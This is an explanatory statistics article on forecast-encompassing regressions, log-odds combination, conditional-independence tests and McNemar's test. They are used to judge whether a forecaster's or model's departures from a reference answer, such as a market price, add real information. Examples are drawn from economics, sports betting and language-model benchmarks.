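# Testing whether a model's departures from a reference model add real information

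## What does it mean for a departure to add information?

Many people and models that make predictions or judgments have access to an answer they could copy. A forecaster can look up the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. A small language model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A doctor sees an algorithm's risk score before deciding whom to admit. In these settings, a person or model may score well against the truth only because the answer they copied was good. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have therefore built tests of whether departures from the available answer carry information about the truth.

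A model can score well by staying close to its reference, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about future events. Half the questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and on one of the two leaderboards the prompt can include the market's own forecast. In autumn 2025 GPT-4.5 led the language models on these market questions, ahead of several newer ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Because market prices are accurate, this earned a good score, but it "reveals little about underlying capabilities". Good scores are still difficult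 to interpret, although AI forecasters have improved since. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, judged several systems in July 2026 statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

The reference, R, is an answer that the system under test could copy. M is the system's own answer, and Y is the true outcome used to score both. The departure is the difference between the two answers on one item, D = M − R. If the reference is a price of 0.60 and the forecaster answers 0.65, the departure is +0.05. When the answers are categories, such as "benign" and "malignant", they can't be subtracted, so a departure is any answer that differs from the reference.

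| Setting | Reference (R) | System (M) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market forecasts | the market price | a forecaster who can see the price | whether the event happens |
| Consensus forecasts | the average of many forecasts | one forecaster | the figure that later comes out |
| Teacher and student | the teacher model's output | a model trained on that output | the correct answer |
| Debate | the majority vote of several models' first answers | their answer after arguing | the correct answer |
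| Human labels | the label a person gave | a model judging the same item | the true label |
| Human overrides | an algorithm's recommendation | a person free to overrule it | what happens |

M adds information when knowing its output improves the best prediction of Y for someone who already has R's output. Suppose that, among all questions priced at 0.70, the event happened equally often whether the forecaster answered 0.65, 0.70 or 0.80, and that the same holds at every other price. Then Y and M are conditionally independent given R, written Y ⊥ M | R, or equivalently P(Y | R, M) = P(Y | R). M adds information exactly when this equality fails. Since M = R + D, the departure D and the full output M give the same information to anyone who already has R, so testing whether D adds information is equivalent to testing whether M does.

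In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test whether human experts know anything that an algorithm could not, with this independence as the null hypothesis. The choice of what to condition on matters a good deal. Their general version conditions on all the data available to the algorithm. The definition used here conditions on the algorithm's prediction alone, a special case that they single out as important.

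### Two ways of keeping score

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Always answering 0.5 scores −ln 2, or about −0.693 nats, per question. A gain of 0.05 nats per question means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes rose by about 5%.

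Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. Both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. If the true probability is q, forecasting p instead of q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)².

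The logarithmic score fits the definition of added information especially well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most a signal can improve the expected log score equals its mutual information with the outcome. The value M adds to R is therefore the value of the two together minus the value of R alone, which is zero exactly when Y ⊥ M | R.

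### Lower error, added information and new evidence

The claim that M improves on R may mean that M has lower error than R, that M's output adds information to R's output, or that M is based on evidence R's makers lacked. None of these implies either of the others.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. R's forecast is based on a clue that points the right way 80% of the time, and M's on a different clue that does so 70% of the time. The clues err independently. Each forecast is the correct probability given that model's clue, so R always gives 0.8 or 0.2 and M always gives 0.7 or 0.3. R's Brier score is 0.16 and M's is 0.21, so R is the better choice if only one can be used. But combining the two forecasts works better than using either alone. When they point the same way, which happens on 62% of questions, the correct probability for that side is about 0.90. When they disagree,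 it is about 0.63 for R's side. The combined forecast has a Brier score of 0.143. Its log loss is 0.447 nats, compared with 0.500 for R alone, so M adds 0.053 nats of information per question despite its higher error.

Alur and colleagues give a similar but less tidy example. The outcome is the sum of a recorded factor X, an unrecorded factor U and some noise. An algorithm sees only X and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both factors, but her prediction is just the sum of their signs plus some noise of her own. For some natural distributions, the algorithm predicts better than she does, even after the best linear rescaling of her predictions. Yet her predictions carry real information about the sign of U, which the algorithm cannot have. A second expert who reported only the sign of X, plus noise, would also predict worse than the algorithm, but would add no information to it.

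A signal can be more useful combined with the reference than alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a doctor and an AI that each independently catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1%. But an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be very useful to a novice and add almost nothing for the expert.

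A model can also lower error without adding information. Suppose that R answers 0.7 on a group of questions where the event happens 80% of the time, and that M changes every 0.7 to 0.8. On these questions R's Brier score is 0.17 and M's is 0.16. The improvement of 0.01 equals the square of R's bias, (0.8 − 0.7)². But M gives the same answer to every question in the group, so it doesn't help anyone tell which of these events are more likely. Someone who has R and knows its bias learns nothing from M. M may still be useful if nobody had noticed the bias, but the information it adds is about R. A test that doesn't allow for such recalibration will wrongly count it as knowledge of the events.

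A forecast can contain information and still score worse than the base rate if it also contains noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains its model of forecasting with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. One forecaster learns the first toss and answers 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another learns the first toss and the result of an unrelated toss, believes both count, and answers 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. By the paper's measure, both forecasters have the same amount of information, but the second also has noise. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.125. The second's is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 from always answering the base rate of 0.25.

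M can add information to R's output without having any evidence that R lacks. Suppose now that R is the muddled forecaster and M the careful one, so R knows everything M knows plus the result of a stray coin toss. R answers 0 both when the first toss was tails and when it was heads but the stray coin fell tails, and M's output distinguishes the two cases. The best prediction from R's output alone has a Brier score of 0.167, and adding M's output lowers it to 0.125.

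This is probably common in practice. When Satopää and colleagues applied their model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, they found that all three methods that had made forecasters more accurate worked mainly by reducing noise, including training meant to remove bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also extract more information. A consensus can therefore be more accurate than its members without containing any fact they did not have.

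Computation can add information, just as noise reduction can. If two analysts read the same long contract and only one works out what a clause implies, her forecast adds information to her colleague's even though they saw the same text. In classical information theory, processing a text cannot create information about anything. Machine-learning researchers therefore also measure *usable* information, the amount that a given class of models can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that computation can create usable information, and *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that it does so only by making existing information more usable.

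Conversely, a forecaster can have new evidence without adding information. They may have read a confidential memo and still submit the market price, or the memo may have no bearing on the question.

A test for new evidence has to condition on R's inputs instead of its output. Holding the inputs fixed also fixes everything that can be calculated from them, so better use of those inputs alone can no longer produce a dependence between M and Y. Alur and colleagues did this with emergency-room doctors, conditioning on the nine inputs to a risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts their test to college advisers, conditioning on the administrative data that an algorithm could use. This is rarely possible for a market price, because nobody has a list of what the traders knew. A test against a market can therefore usually show whether M adds information to the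 price, but not whether M used evidence the traders lacked or made better use of the same evidence.

All of this assumes the best possible use of M's output, which people may not manage. Amin and colleagues prove that the gain a person gets from an AI's advice equals the information it adds minus a penalty for misusing it, so the gain can be negative. Suppose that R is a well-calibrated 0.7 and M has copied it. A reader who started at even odds and treats the two as independent opinions will arrive at about 0.84. Their expected Brier score will be 0.021 worse than if they had used R alone, even though M added no information. Added information also doesn't always change a decision. In an example from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a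 loss of 50. Taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in three, so a well-founded move from 0.7 to 0.8 has no value to that person because they would take it either way.

### Why neither a total score nor agreement settles the matter

Suppose R assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 questions, and 80 resolve "yes". System A answers 0.8 on all of them. System B answers 0.8 on fifty, of which 45 resolve "yes", and 0.6 on the other fifty, of which 35 do. Both systems have a Brier score of 0.16, against R's 0.17, and both differ from R by exactly 0.1 on every question, so neither the total scores nor the size of the departures can distinguish them. But A has only corrected R's bias, while B has separated events that happen 90% of the time from events that happen 70% of the time. The best Brier score achievable from R's answers alone is 0.16. Adding A's answers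 doesn't improve it, but adding B's lowers it to 0.15.

Measuring the score relative to the reference does not show whether a departure adds information. Meteorologists do this with skill scores, which Gneiting and Raftery define so that the reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. With R as the reference, submitting R unchanged scores 0. Systems A and B both score about 0.06, while the forecaster with the weaker clue, who did add information, scores −0.31. Subtracting one system's standalone value from the other's fails for the same reason. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that such a difference can be negative, whereas an extra variable is at worst useless.

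We learn even less from a low score when there is no reference score to compare it with. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that always answering the correct base rate b earns an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). For events that happen 5% of the time, this is 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about constant forecasts on unbalanced sets of questions.

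One would expect a correlation of 0.994 with the price from a copier, but also from a forecaster who departs from the price rarely, slightly and for good reason. Dominus (2026) cautions in *The Copier Line* that resemblance does not establish copying. Withholding the price does not rule out copying, since Paleka and colleagues observe that a model's training data or search results may have included human forecasts. They propose showing the price openly and measuring the system's edge over it. That edge has to be measured against the best prediction that R's output allows, after correcting R's bias. Whether M's departures add information depends on how that prediction compares with the best one from R and M together, which an encompassing regression estimates.

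## How does an encompassing test work?

Encompassing tests grew out of research on combining forecasts. In 1969 Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. People with two forecasts of the same thing usually tried to find out which was better and discarded the other. Bates and Granger advised against this in *The Combination of Forecasts* (reprinted in Granger's collected papers, 2001) because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use variables that the other forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables, though combining doesn't always help in the second case.

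If one forecast has nothing to contribute, the best combination gives it no weight. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, therefore define R as encompassing M if R should get all the weight. Chong and Hendry (1986) introduced the test in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* to evaluate models of whole economies, which had too many equations to test every part formally with the data available. Their test needs nothing from a model's owners except its forecasts, so it also works when R is a market price.

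### Three regressions

Economists have used three versions of the test, which Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compare. Each is a regression of the outcome on the two forecasts:

- Free weights: Y = a + b·R + c·M + error
- Weights that sum to one: Y = a + (1 − λ)·R + λ·M + error
- R's weight fixed at one: Y = a + R + c·M + error

When the weights sum to one, subtracting R from both sides gives Y − R = a + λD + error, which is a regression of R's error on the departure. When R's weight is fixed at one, the same step gives a regression of R's error on M's output. Chong and Hendry used this second form. The reasoning, as the Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains, is that a forecast's error is whatever the forecast failed to capture, so a rival that can explain the error must have captured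 some of it.

Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, argued that the weights should not have to sum to one, because both should be zero if both forecasts are pure noise. The regression also needs a constant, because without one even two useless forecasts would get some weight for being near the outcome's average. If both weights differ from zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks. If only R's weight differs from zero, R already contains whatever is useful in M. Fair and Shiller used the same regression in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (1990) to compare several kinds of models of US economic growth.

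Free weights are hard to estimate when the forecasts are nearly identical. Fair and Shiller compared two commercial forecasts of US output, from Data Resources Incorporated (DRI) and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates, and found them too similar to tell whether either added information to the other. A model that stays close to the market price creates the same problem. GPT-4.5's forecasts have a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, which makes the standard error on M's weight about nine times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. A weight that is not significantly different from zero is then very weak evidence about whether M adds information.

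Clements and Harvey define encompassing by a zero weight on M in the free-weight regression, and they show that the other two versions can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on two unrelated factors. R's probabilities are calculated from the first factor as if the second did not exist, which makes them too extreme. M uses a third variable, which is correlated with the first factor but has no effect on the outcome. M therefore adds no information to R, so R encompasses it. The table gives the weights each regression would produce with unlimited data, and how often a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected a zero weight on M in favor of a positive one in simulated samples of 500 forecasts.

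| Regression | Weight on R | Weight on M | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | 0.87 | 0.00 | 5.5% |
| Weights that sum to one | 0.94 | +0.06 | 15.6% |
| R's weight fixed at one | 1 | −0.06 | 1.5% |

R works best here when it is shrunk towards the average, with a weight of 0.87. The free-weight regression can do that directly. When the weights have to sum to one, the only way to shrink R is to mix in some of M, so M gets a positive weight. When R's weight is fixed at one, the only way is to subtract some of M, so M gets a negative weight. In both cases M's weight corrects a fault in R and has nothing to do with the information in M. When Clements and Harvey also made the forecasts biased, the false-positive rate with weights that sum to one rose to 32.9%.

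The three versions agree when R makes the best use of its own information, for instance because it comes from a regression fitted to the same kind of data. Forecasts by people and language models often don't meet this condition, so free weights are the safer choice. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Granger and Ramanathan found in 1984 that free weights also give the most accurate combination in the sample used to fit them. This is because the other two versions are restricted forms of the same regression.

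Freeing the weights usually reduces power only slightly. Clements and Harvey simulated a case in which the variables behind R and M mattered equally. The free-weight test detected M's contribution in 25% of samples of 25 forecasts, 63% of samples of 100 and 88% of samples of 200. The version with weights that sum to one detected it in only 50% of samples of 100.

### The departure coefficient

The version with weights that sum to one remains useful because its coefficient, λ, has a simple meaning. It is the fraction of each departure that should be added to R. Suppose that someone adds a fraction w of every departure, which gives the forecast R + wD. Its error is (Y − R) − wD. Without an intercept, its mean squared error is

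MSE(R + wD) = E[(Y − R)²] − 2w·E[(Y − R)D] + w²·E[D²].

The first term is R's own mean squared error. The expression is a parabola in w, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best fraction:

λ = E[(Y − R)D] / E[D²].

The numerator is positive when M tends to depart from R in the direction of the truth. Using λ to replace the numerator gives the change in error from any choice of w:

MSE(R + wD) − MSE(R) = E[D²](w² − 2wλ).

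Replacing R by M means setting w to 1, so

MSE(M) − MSE(R) = E[D²](1 − 2λ).

M therefore has a lower error than R only if λ is above 1/2. But departures are worth using whenever λ is above 0, because any w between 0 and 2λ improves on R. The best choice, w = λ, lowers the error by λ²·E[D²].

Suppose that E[D²] is 0.04, so a typical departure is about 0.2, and that λ is 0.3. M's mean squared error is then 0.04 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.016 higher than R's, so R is the better choice if only one can be used. But the best combination of the two, R + 0.3D, has an error 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.0036 lower than R's. If R's forecast is 0.60 and M's is 0.80, this combination gives 0.66. Even an average of the two, with w at 0.5, would have an error 0.002 lower than R's.

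The one-half rule explains why comparing errors can't replace an encompassing test. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Perfomance*, points out that a low mean squared error is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. If R encompasses M, so that λ is 0, R must have the lower error. But R also has the lower error when λ is 0.3 or 0.45, and in those cases anyone who uses R alone is wasting information. (When M's model contains R's as a special case, noise from estimating the extra parameters also inflates M's error, which is what a correction by Clark and West is for.)

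With E[D²] still at 0.04, different values of λ have these consequences:

| λ | Error of M minus error of R | Error of R + λD minus error of R | Best use of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.064 | −0.0036 | move a little the opposite way |
| 0 | +0.040 | 0 | ignore it |
| 0.3 | +0.016 | −0.0036 | go 30% of the way |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.010 | average the two |
| 1 | −0.040 | −0.040 | adopt M's answer |
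| 1.5 | −0.080 | −0.090 | go half as far again |

A coefficient of 0 means the departures have no linear relation to R's errors, so on average each departure adds its full square to M's squared error. At 1, M's answers need no adjustment towards or away from R. Above 1, M departs in the right direction but not far enough.

Sensible forecasts can produce values of λ outside the range from 0 to 1, as Fair and Shiller show. Suppose a commercial firm issues its forecast early in the quarter and makes the best use of what is known by then. A survey of economists comes out in the middle of the quarter, after more news, but only a third of the respondents take that news into account. The survey average therefore moves only a third as far as it should. If R is the firm's forecast and M is the survey average, λ is 3. If R is the survey average and M is the firm's forecast, λ is −2, so when the firm's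 forecast is below the survey average, the outcome tends to be above the survey average. The firm has no special knowledge and has made no error, but its forecast shows what the survey average would have been without the news, and so how far the news moved it.

Something like this happened in Fair and Shiller's data on US output between 1976 and 1986. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they estimated a weight of 2.36 on the American survey they used and −1.25 on DRI's forecast, both statistically significant. Clements and Harvey note that most tests for encompassing check only for a positive weight on M. Such a test would have missed the information in DRI's forecast.

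One can test whether λ is zero by computing the product (Y − R)D for every item and checking whether the average product is further from zero than chance would explain. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) states the encompassing condition as an expected value of zero for this product, which is R's error times the difference between the two errors. According to the paper, the products can have heavy tails, meaning that a few items with very large errors can dominate the average. Harvey and colleagues found that the ordinary regression test is unreliable when forecast errors are not normally distributed, and proposed more robust alternatives. One alternative divides the average product by its standard error and is the basis of the squared-error tests that Clements and Harvey recommend.

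The usual standard errors can be unreliable when M or R comes from a model with estimated parameters. West (2000), in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing*, shows that if neither forecast encompasses the other, the usual confidence intervals for the weights can be much too narrow, particularly when the models were fitted to few observations and used to make many forecasts.

Leaving out the intercept simplifies the algebra, but it lets λ reflect bias in R. In the previous section's example, system A only corrected R's bias, while system B separated the more likely events from the less likely. Without an intercept, λ is 1 for both. With an intercept, the constant absorbs R's bias. System B's coefficient is still 1, but system A's can't be estimated because its departures never vary.

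### Probabilities and log-odds

The regressions above can be used for probabilities because the Brier score is a squared error. Clements and Harvey also fit these linear combinations with the logarithmic score, and in their examples R encompasses M in the same cases under both scores. But a linear combination of probabilities can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and is an awkward way to combine independent evidence.

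The two forecasters with independent clues from the previous section illustrate the problem. R always answered 0.8 or 0.2, and M always answered 0.7 or 0.3. With weights that sum to one, λ is about 0.25 and the combined Brier score is 0.154, compared with 0.160 for R alone. Free weights achieve the best possible score, 0.143, with 0.89 on R, 0.68 on M and a constant of −0.29. These weights sum to more than one because two clues that point the same way justify more confidence than either forecaster has.

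The pattern is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds and has no upper or lower limit. Independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds, so in this example the best combination is just the sum of the two forecasts' log-odds, with a weight of 1 on each and no constant. This suggests a logit regression, which models the log-odds of the outcome:

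log-odds of Y = a + b·logit(R) + c·logit(M),

where logit(R) means the log-odds of R's forecast. If c is 0, M adds nothing in this form. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to move them slightly inwards first, and the result can depend on how far.

The coefficient c gives the weight to put on M but doesn't measure how much M improves the predictions. To measure that, one also fits a baseline regression with R alone, a + b·logit(R), and compares the two fits. The incremental log-likelihood is the average log probability that the full regression gave to the actual outcomes, minus the same average for the baseline. For the two clues, it is the 0.053 nats per item found earlier.

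The baseline has to include a and b, not just R's unadjusted forecast. Compared with the unadjusted forecast, system A appears to gain 0.026 nats per question. Once the baseline corrects R's bias, A's gain falls to zero, while system B still gains 0.032.

Adding a variable never makes a regression fit worse on the data used to estimate it, so some of the measured gain will be due to chance. One remedy is to estimate the coefficients on some questions and measure the gain on others, where it can be negative. Another is a likelihood-ratio test. If c is 0, twice the total gain over all questions should exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A gain of 0.053 nats on each of 100 independent questions gives 10.6, which is convincing. With a gain of 0.002 nats per question, it would take nearly 1,000 questions to reach 3.84.

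Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, ran a test in log-odds on Italian football. The reference was the bookmakers' final odds, adjusted to remove their profit margin, and M was a standard statistical model of how many goals each team scores. M alone picked the right result nearly as often as the market, in 53.4% of matches compared with 54.8%. Pitcan combined the two with weights that summed to one, choosing M's weight on 2,280 matches and testing the combination on 2,660 later ones. The best weight on M was 0.000, and any positive weight made the forecasts worse in both periods. A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model but zero when combined with the bookmakers' odds, because the odds already reflected the information it added to the goals model.

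When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight on M, the goals model, was −0.225. The market's probabilities for home wins were slightly too cautious and M's were more cautious still, so subtracting some of M made the market's forecasts bolder. The negative weight therefore did not mean that M was informative in reverse. Clements and Harvey found the same artefact, in which R's miscalibration appears as a weight on M because the weights must sum to one. The gain was also too small to distinguish from zero on the later matches. A regression with free weights on the log-odds could have made the market's forecasts bolder without using M. Researchers now also estimate such weights for AI forecasters, with the market price as R.

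### An application to recession forecasts

Economists often use encompassing tests on recession forecasts, because several forecasts are usually available and recessions are too rare for accuracy alone to be informative. Clements and Harvey tested whether individual economists' forecasts added information to the average of a long-running US survey in which economists give the probability that output will fall. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the average encompassed four of the five people they examined, each of whom had answered more than sixty times. The fifth added information, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.05 under the two scoring rules, though one such result in five is weak evidence of unusual skill. Also one quarter ahead, the survey average and a simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates each added information to the other. Four quarters ahead, the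 model encompassed the survey.

A recent example uses log-odds. In *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, Billakanti and Shin (2025) convert each of about 120 monthly economic series into a yes-or-no signal of whether it is unusually weak, then predict recessions from these signals. For each month from 1990 to 2024, they compare the resulting probabilities with those of models that use the original numbers, with all models trained only on earlier data. Three months ahead, the new forecast has a Brier score of 0.049, against 0.069 for the same kind of regression on the original numbers and 0.062 for a more flexible machine-learning method.

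Billakanti and Shin tested whether the older methods still added information by regressing the occurrence of a recession on the log-odds of both forecasts. They used a probit regression, which is very similar to a logit but has coefficients roughly 0.6 times as large. In the table, R is the forecast from the yes-or-no signals and M is the forecast from the original numbers.

| Months ahead | Method behind M | Coefficient on R | Coefficient on M | p-value for M |
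|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | same regression | 0.630 | 0.003 | 0.958 |
| 3 | machine learning | 0.592 | 0.026 | 0.689 |
| 6 | same regression | 0.331 | 0.049 | 0.444 |
| 6 | machine learning | 0.298 | 0.049 | 0.288 |
| 12 | same regression | 0.595 | −0.097 | 0.405 |
| 12 | machine learning | 0.350 | 0.077 | 0.069 |

Three months ahead, R's coefficient of about 0.6 corresponds to a weight of roughly one in a logit regression, and M's weight is close to zero. With the roles reversed, someone who already had the older forecast would gain a good deal from the new one. The evidence is less clear twelve months ahead, where the machine-learning forecast may contribute something. The data cover 420 months, but all 36 recession months come from just four recessions, so a large p-value for M could mean either that M has nothing to add or that there were too few recessions to detect what it adds.

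### What a linear test can miss

A weight of zero on M means M doesn't help in a linear combination, either of probabilities or of log-odds, but M could still be informative in other ways. Suppose R gives 0.7 on a large group of questions, while M gives 0.7 on half of them, 0.6 on a quarter and 0.8 on a quarter. The event happens 60% of the time when M matches R, and 80% of the time when M differs in either direction. M's forecasts then have no correlation with the outcome, so λ is 0. But using this pattern would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. λ can also be 0 when M's departures help on some questions and hurt on others, because the effects can cancel out.

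M can also appear to add information when it doesn't. Bets on unlikely outcomes tend to win less often than their odds imply, and bets on favourites more often. If R is the market price and M is R with this bias removed, M is a function of R and can't add information to it. But the correction is a curve, and a linear regression can only fit a straight line to R, so it will give weight to M even though a more flexible function of R would make M redundant.

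*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a test that deals with the curve. The analyst predicts Y from R, and separately M from R, using any suitable method, including machine learning, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each item. If M adds nothing to R, these products should average zero, and the test divides their average by its standard error. The free-weight regression does essentially the same thing with straight lines. The new test is valid if the two predictions improve fast enough as the number of items, n, grows. The product of their mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, so neither prediction needs to be especially good.

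This test still misses the example with departures in both directions, because the products average zero there too. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) describes a test designed to detect any way M could lower the squared error of a prediction that already uses R. For a yes-or-no outcome, this covers every kind of added information, because the probability of "yes" is the only thing to predict.

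No test can do this without assumptions. Shah and Peters prove that if R can take any value on a continuous scale, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% in every possible case where M adds nothing will also detect added information at most 5% of the time, whatever information M contains. Such a test is no better than one that ignores the data and reports added information at random 5% of the time.

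In the proof, we suppose that M adds information to R, then change R very slightly by writing M's answer into its digits from the twentieth decimal place onwards. The altered R contains M's answer, so M adds nothing to it. But the two sets of data are practically identical, so a test that finds added information in the original will also find it in the altered version, where that conclusion is false. A test that never makes this error therefore can't detect added information when it is real.

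The theorem doesn't apply if R takes only a limited number of values, because one can then test for a relation between M and Y separately at each value. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that with enough data such a test will detect any dependence. Market prices in whole cents take only 99 values between 0 and 1, but a set of 122 market questions, like the one on which GPT-4.5 did so well, averages barely more than one question per price. Researchers therefore have to pool questions with similar prices and assume that events priced at 0.61 behave much like events priced at 0.62.

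Smoothness of this kind is one of several assumptions that *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists as making testing possible. Others are that the data follow a known type of model, or that one knows how M's answers vary when R is held fixed. Relaxing the limit on false positives helps only partly. Most practical tests guarantee only that the false-positive rate in any given situation will approach 5% as the data grow, not how soon. Sutherland proves that every test with this weaker guarantee is still nearly powerless against some forms of dependence, although some have power against many others.

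In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) examined one widely used family of tests and traced its false positives mainly to errors in the estimated relation between the conditioning variable and the others. They argue that hidden dependence, such as a rival's forecast in the twentieth decimal place of a market price, which nobody expects in a real price, doesn't explain why popular tests so often fail on real data. Because errors in that estimated relation can cause false positives, the prediction from R alone matters most in a test of departures. If that prediction omits something R's output could have supplied, and M's output is related to what was omitted, the test will attribute to M information that was already in R.

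## What does accuracy on the disagreements show?

Many answers, such as a diagnosis or a multiple-choice exam answer, are either right or wrong. M and R then either agree or disagree on each item, and a few counts can replace the regression.

Let d be the share of items on which M and R give different answers. The accuracy of each is an average over the items where they agree and the items where they disagree:

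acc(M) = (1 − d)·acc(M | agree) + d·acc(M | disagree)

acc(R) = (1 − d)·acc(R | agree) + d·acc(R | disagree)

Where M and R agree, they are right or wrong together, so the terms for agreement are equal and cancel out:

acc(M) − acc(R) = d·[acc(M | disagree) − acc(R | disagree)].

The whole gap in accuracy therefore comes from the disagreement set, so the gap can't be larger than d. A model that departs from R on 2% of items can't score more than two percentage points above or below R.

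Two models can also have similar accuracy when many of their answers differ. Khan and T (2026) compared 8-bit and 6-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in *One Model, Two Precisions*. On 8,398 multiple-choice questions, the 8-bit version scored 49.5% and the 6-bit version 49.8%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. The 0.3-point gap comes entirely from those questions, so dividing it by 0.158 shows that the 6-bit version was about two points more accurate on them.

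If there are only two possible answers, exactly one of M and R is right on each disagreement. If M is right on a fraction a of the disagreements, R is right on 1 − a, and the gap is d(2a − 1). M therefore beats R only if it is right on more than half of them. With answers coded as 0 and 1, a equals the λ fitted without an intercept, so this condition is the same as the one-half rule.

### McNemar's test

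M may be right on more than half the disagreements by luck. The usual test for this comes from *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947). Let b be the number of items that only R gets right, and c the number that only M gets right. If M and R are equally accurate, each of these b + c items is as likely to be one that M got right as one that R got right, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) will then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

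*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks. A new method and an old one both succeed on 7 tasks and both fail on 4. The new method alone succeeds on 8, and the old one alone on 1. The test uses only the nine tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails. Nine fair coin flips would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the new method is probably better.

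The other 11 tasks add the same amount to both scores, so they can't show which method is better. People who compare two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions ignore this and overestimate the uncertainty. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) consider a typical comparison between a language model and a compressed copy, where each is right about half the time and exactly one is right on 10% of questions. Treating the scores as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. Using an exact version of McNemar's test, they found that compression lowered one Llama 3.1 model's accuracy by 0.79 percentage points (p ≈ 0.00002).

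### Flagging an error and correcting it

McNemar's test shows whether M's answers are better than R's, but not whether M's departures contain information. For example, R might get 900 of 1,000 two-answer items right, while M departs from R on 100 items and is right on 40 of them.

| | Items | R right | M right |
|---|---|---|---|
| M agrees with R | 900 | 840 (93.3%) | 840 (93.3%) |
| M departs from R | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
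| All items | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |

M gets 20 fewer items right than R, and McNemar's statistic is 20²/100 = 4 (exact p = 0.057), which is borderline evidence that M is worse. But M's departures are far from random. If M had picked 100 items at random and given the opposite of R's answer, it would have been right on about 10. It got 40 right, which is more than ten standard deviations higher. M's accuracy on the disagreements has to exceed 50% for M to replace R, but the departures are informative if that accuracy differs from R's error rate, here 10%. A λ of 0.1 would not show any added information here, because even random departures are right whenever R is wrong.

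Someone who knows only that R is right 90% of the time can give each of its answers a probability of 0.9, for a Brier score of 0.09. If they also see M's answers, they can use 0.933 where M agrees and 0.6 where it departs, which lowers the score to 0.08. M's departures therefore help identify which of R's answers are less reliable, but they should still choose R's answer every time, because it is right 60% of the time even where M departs.

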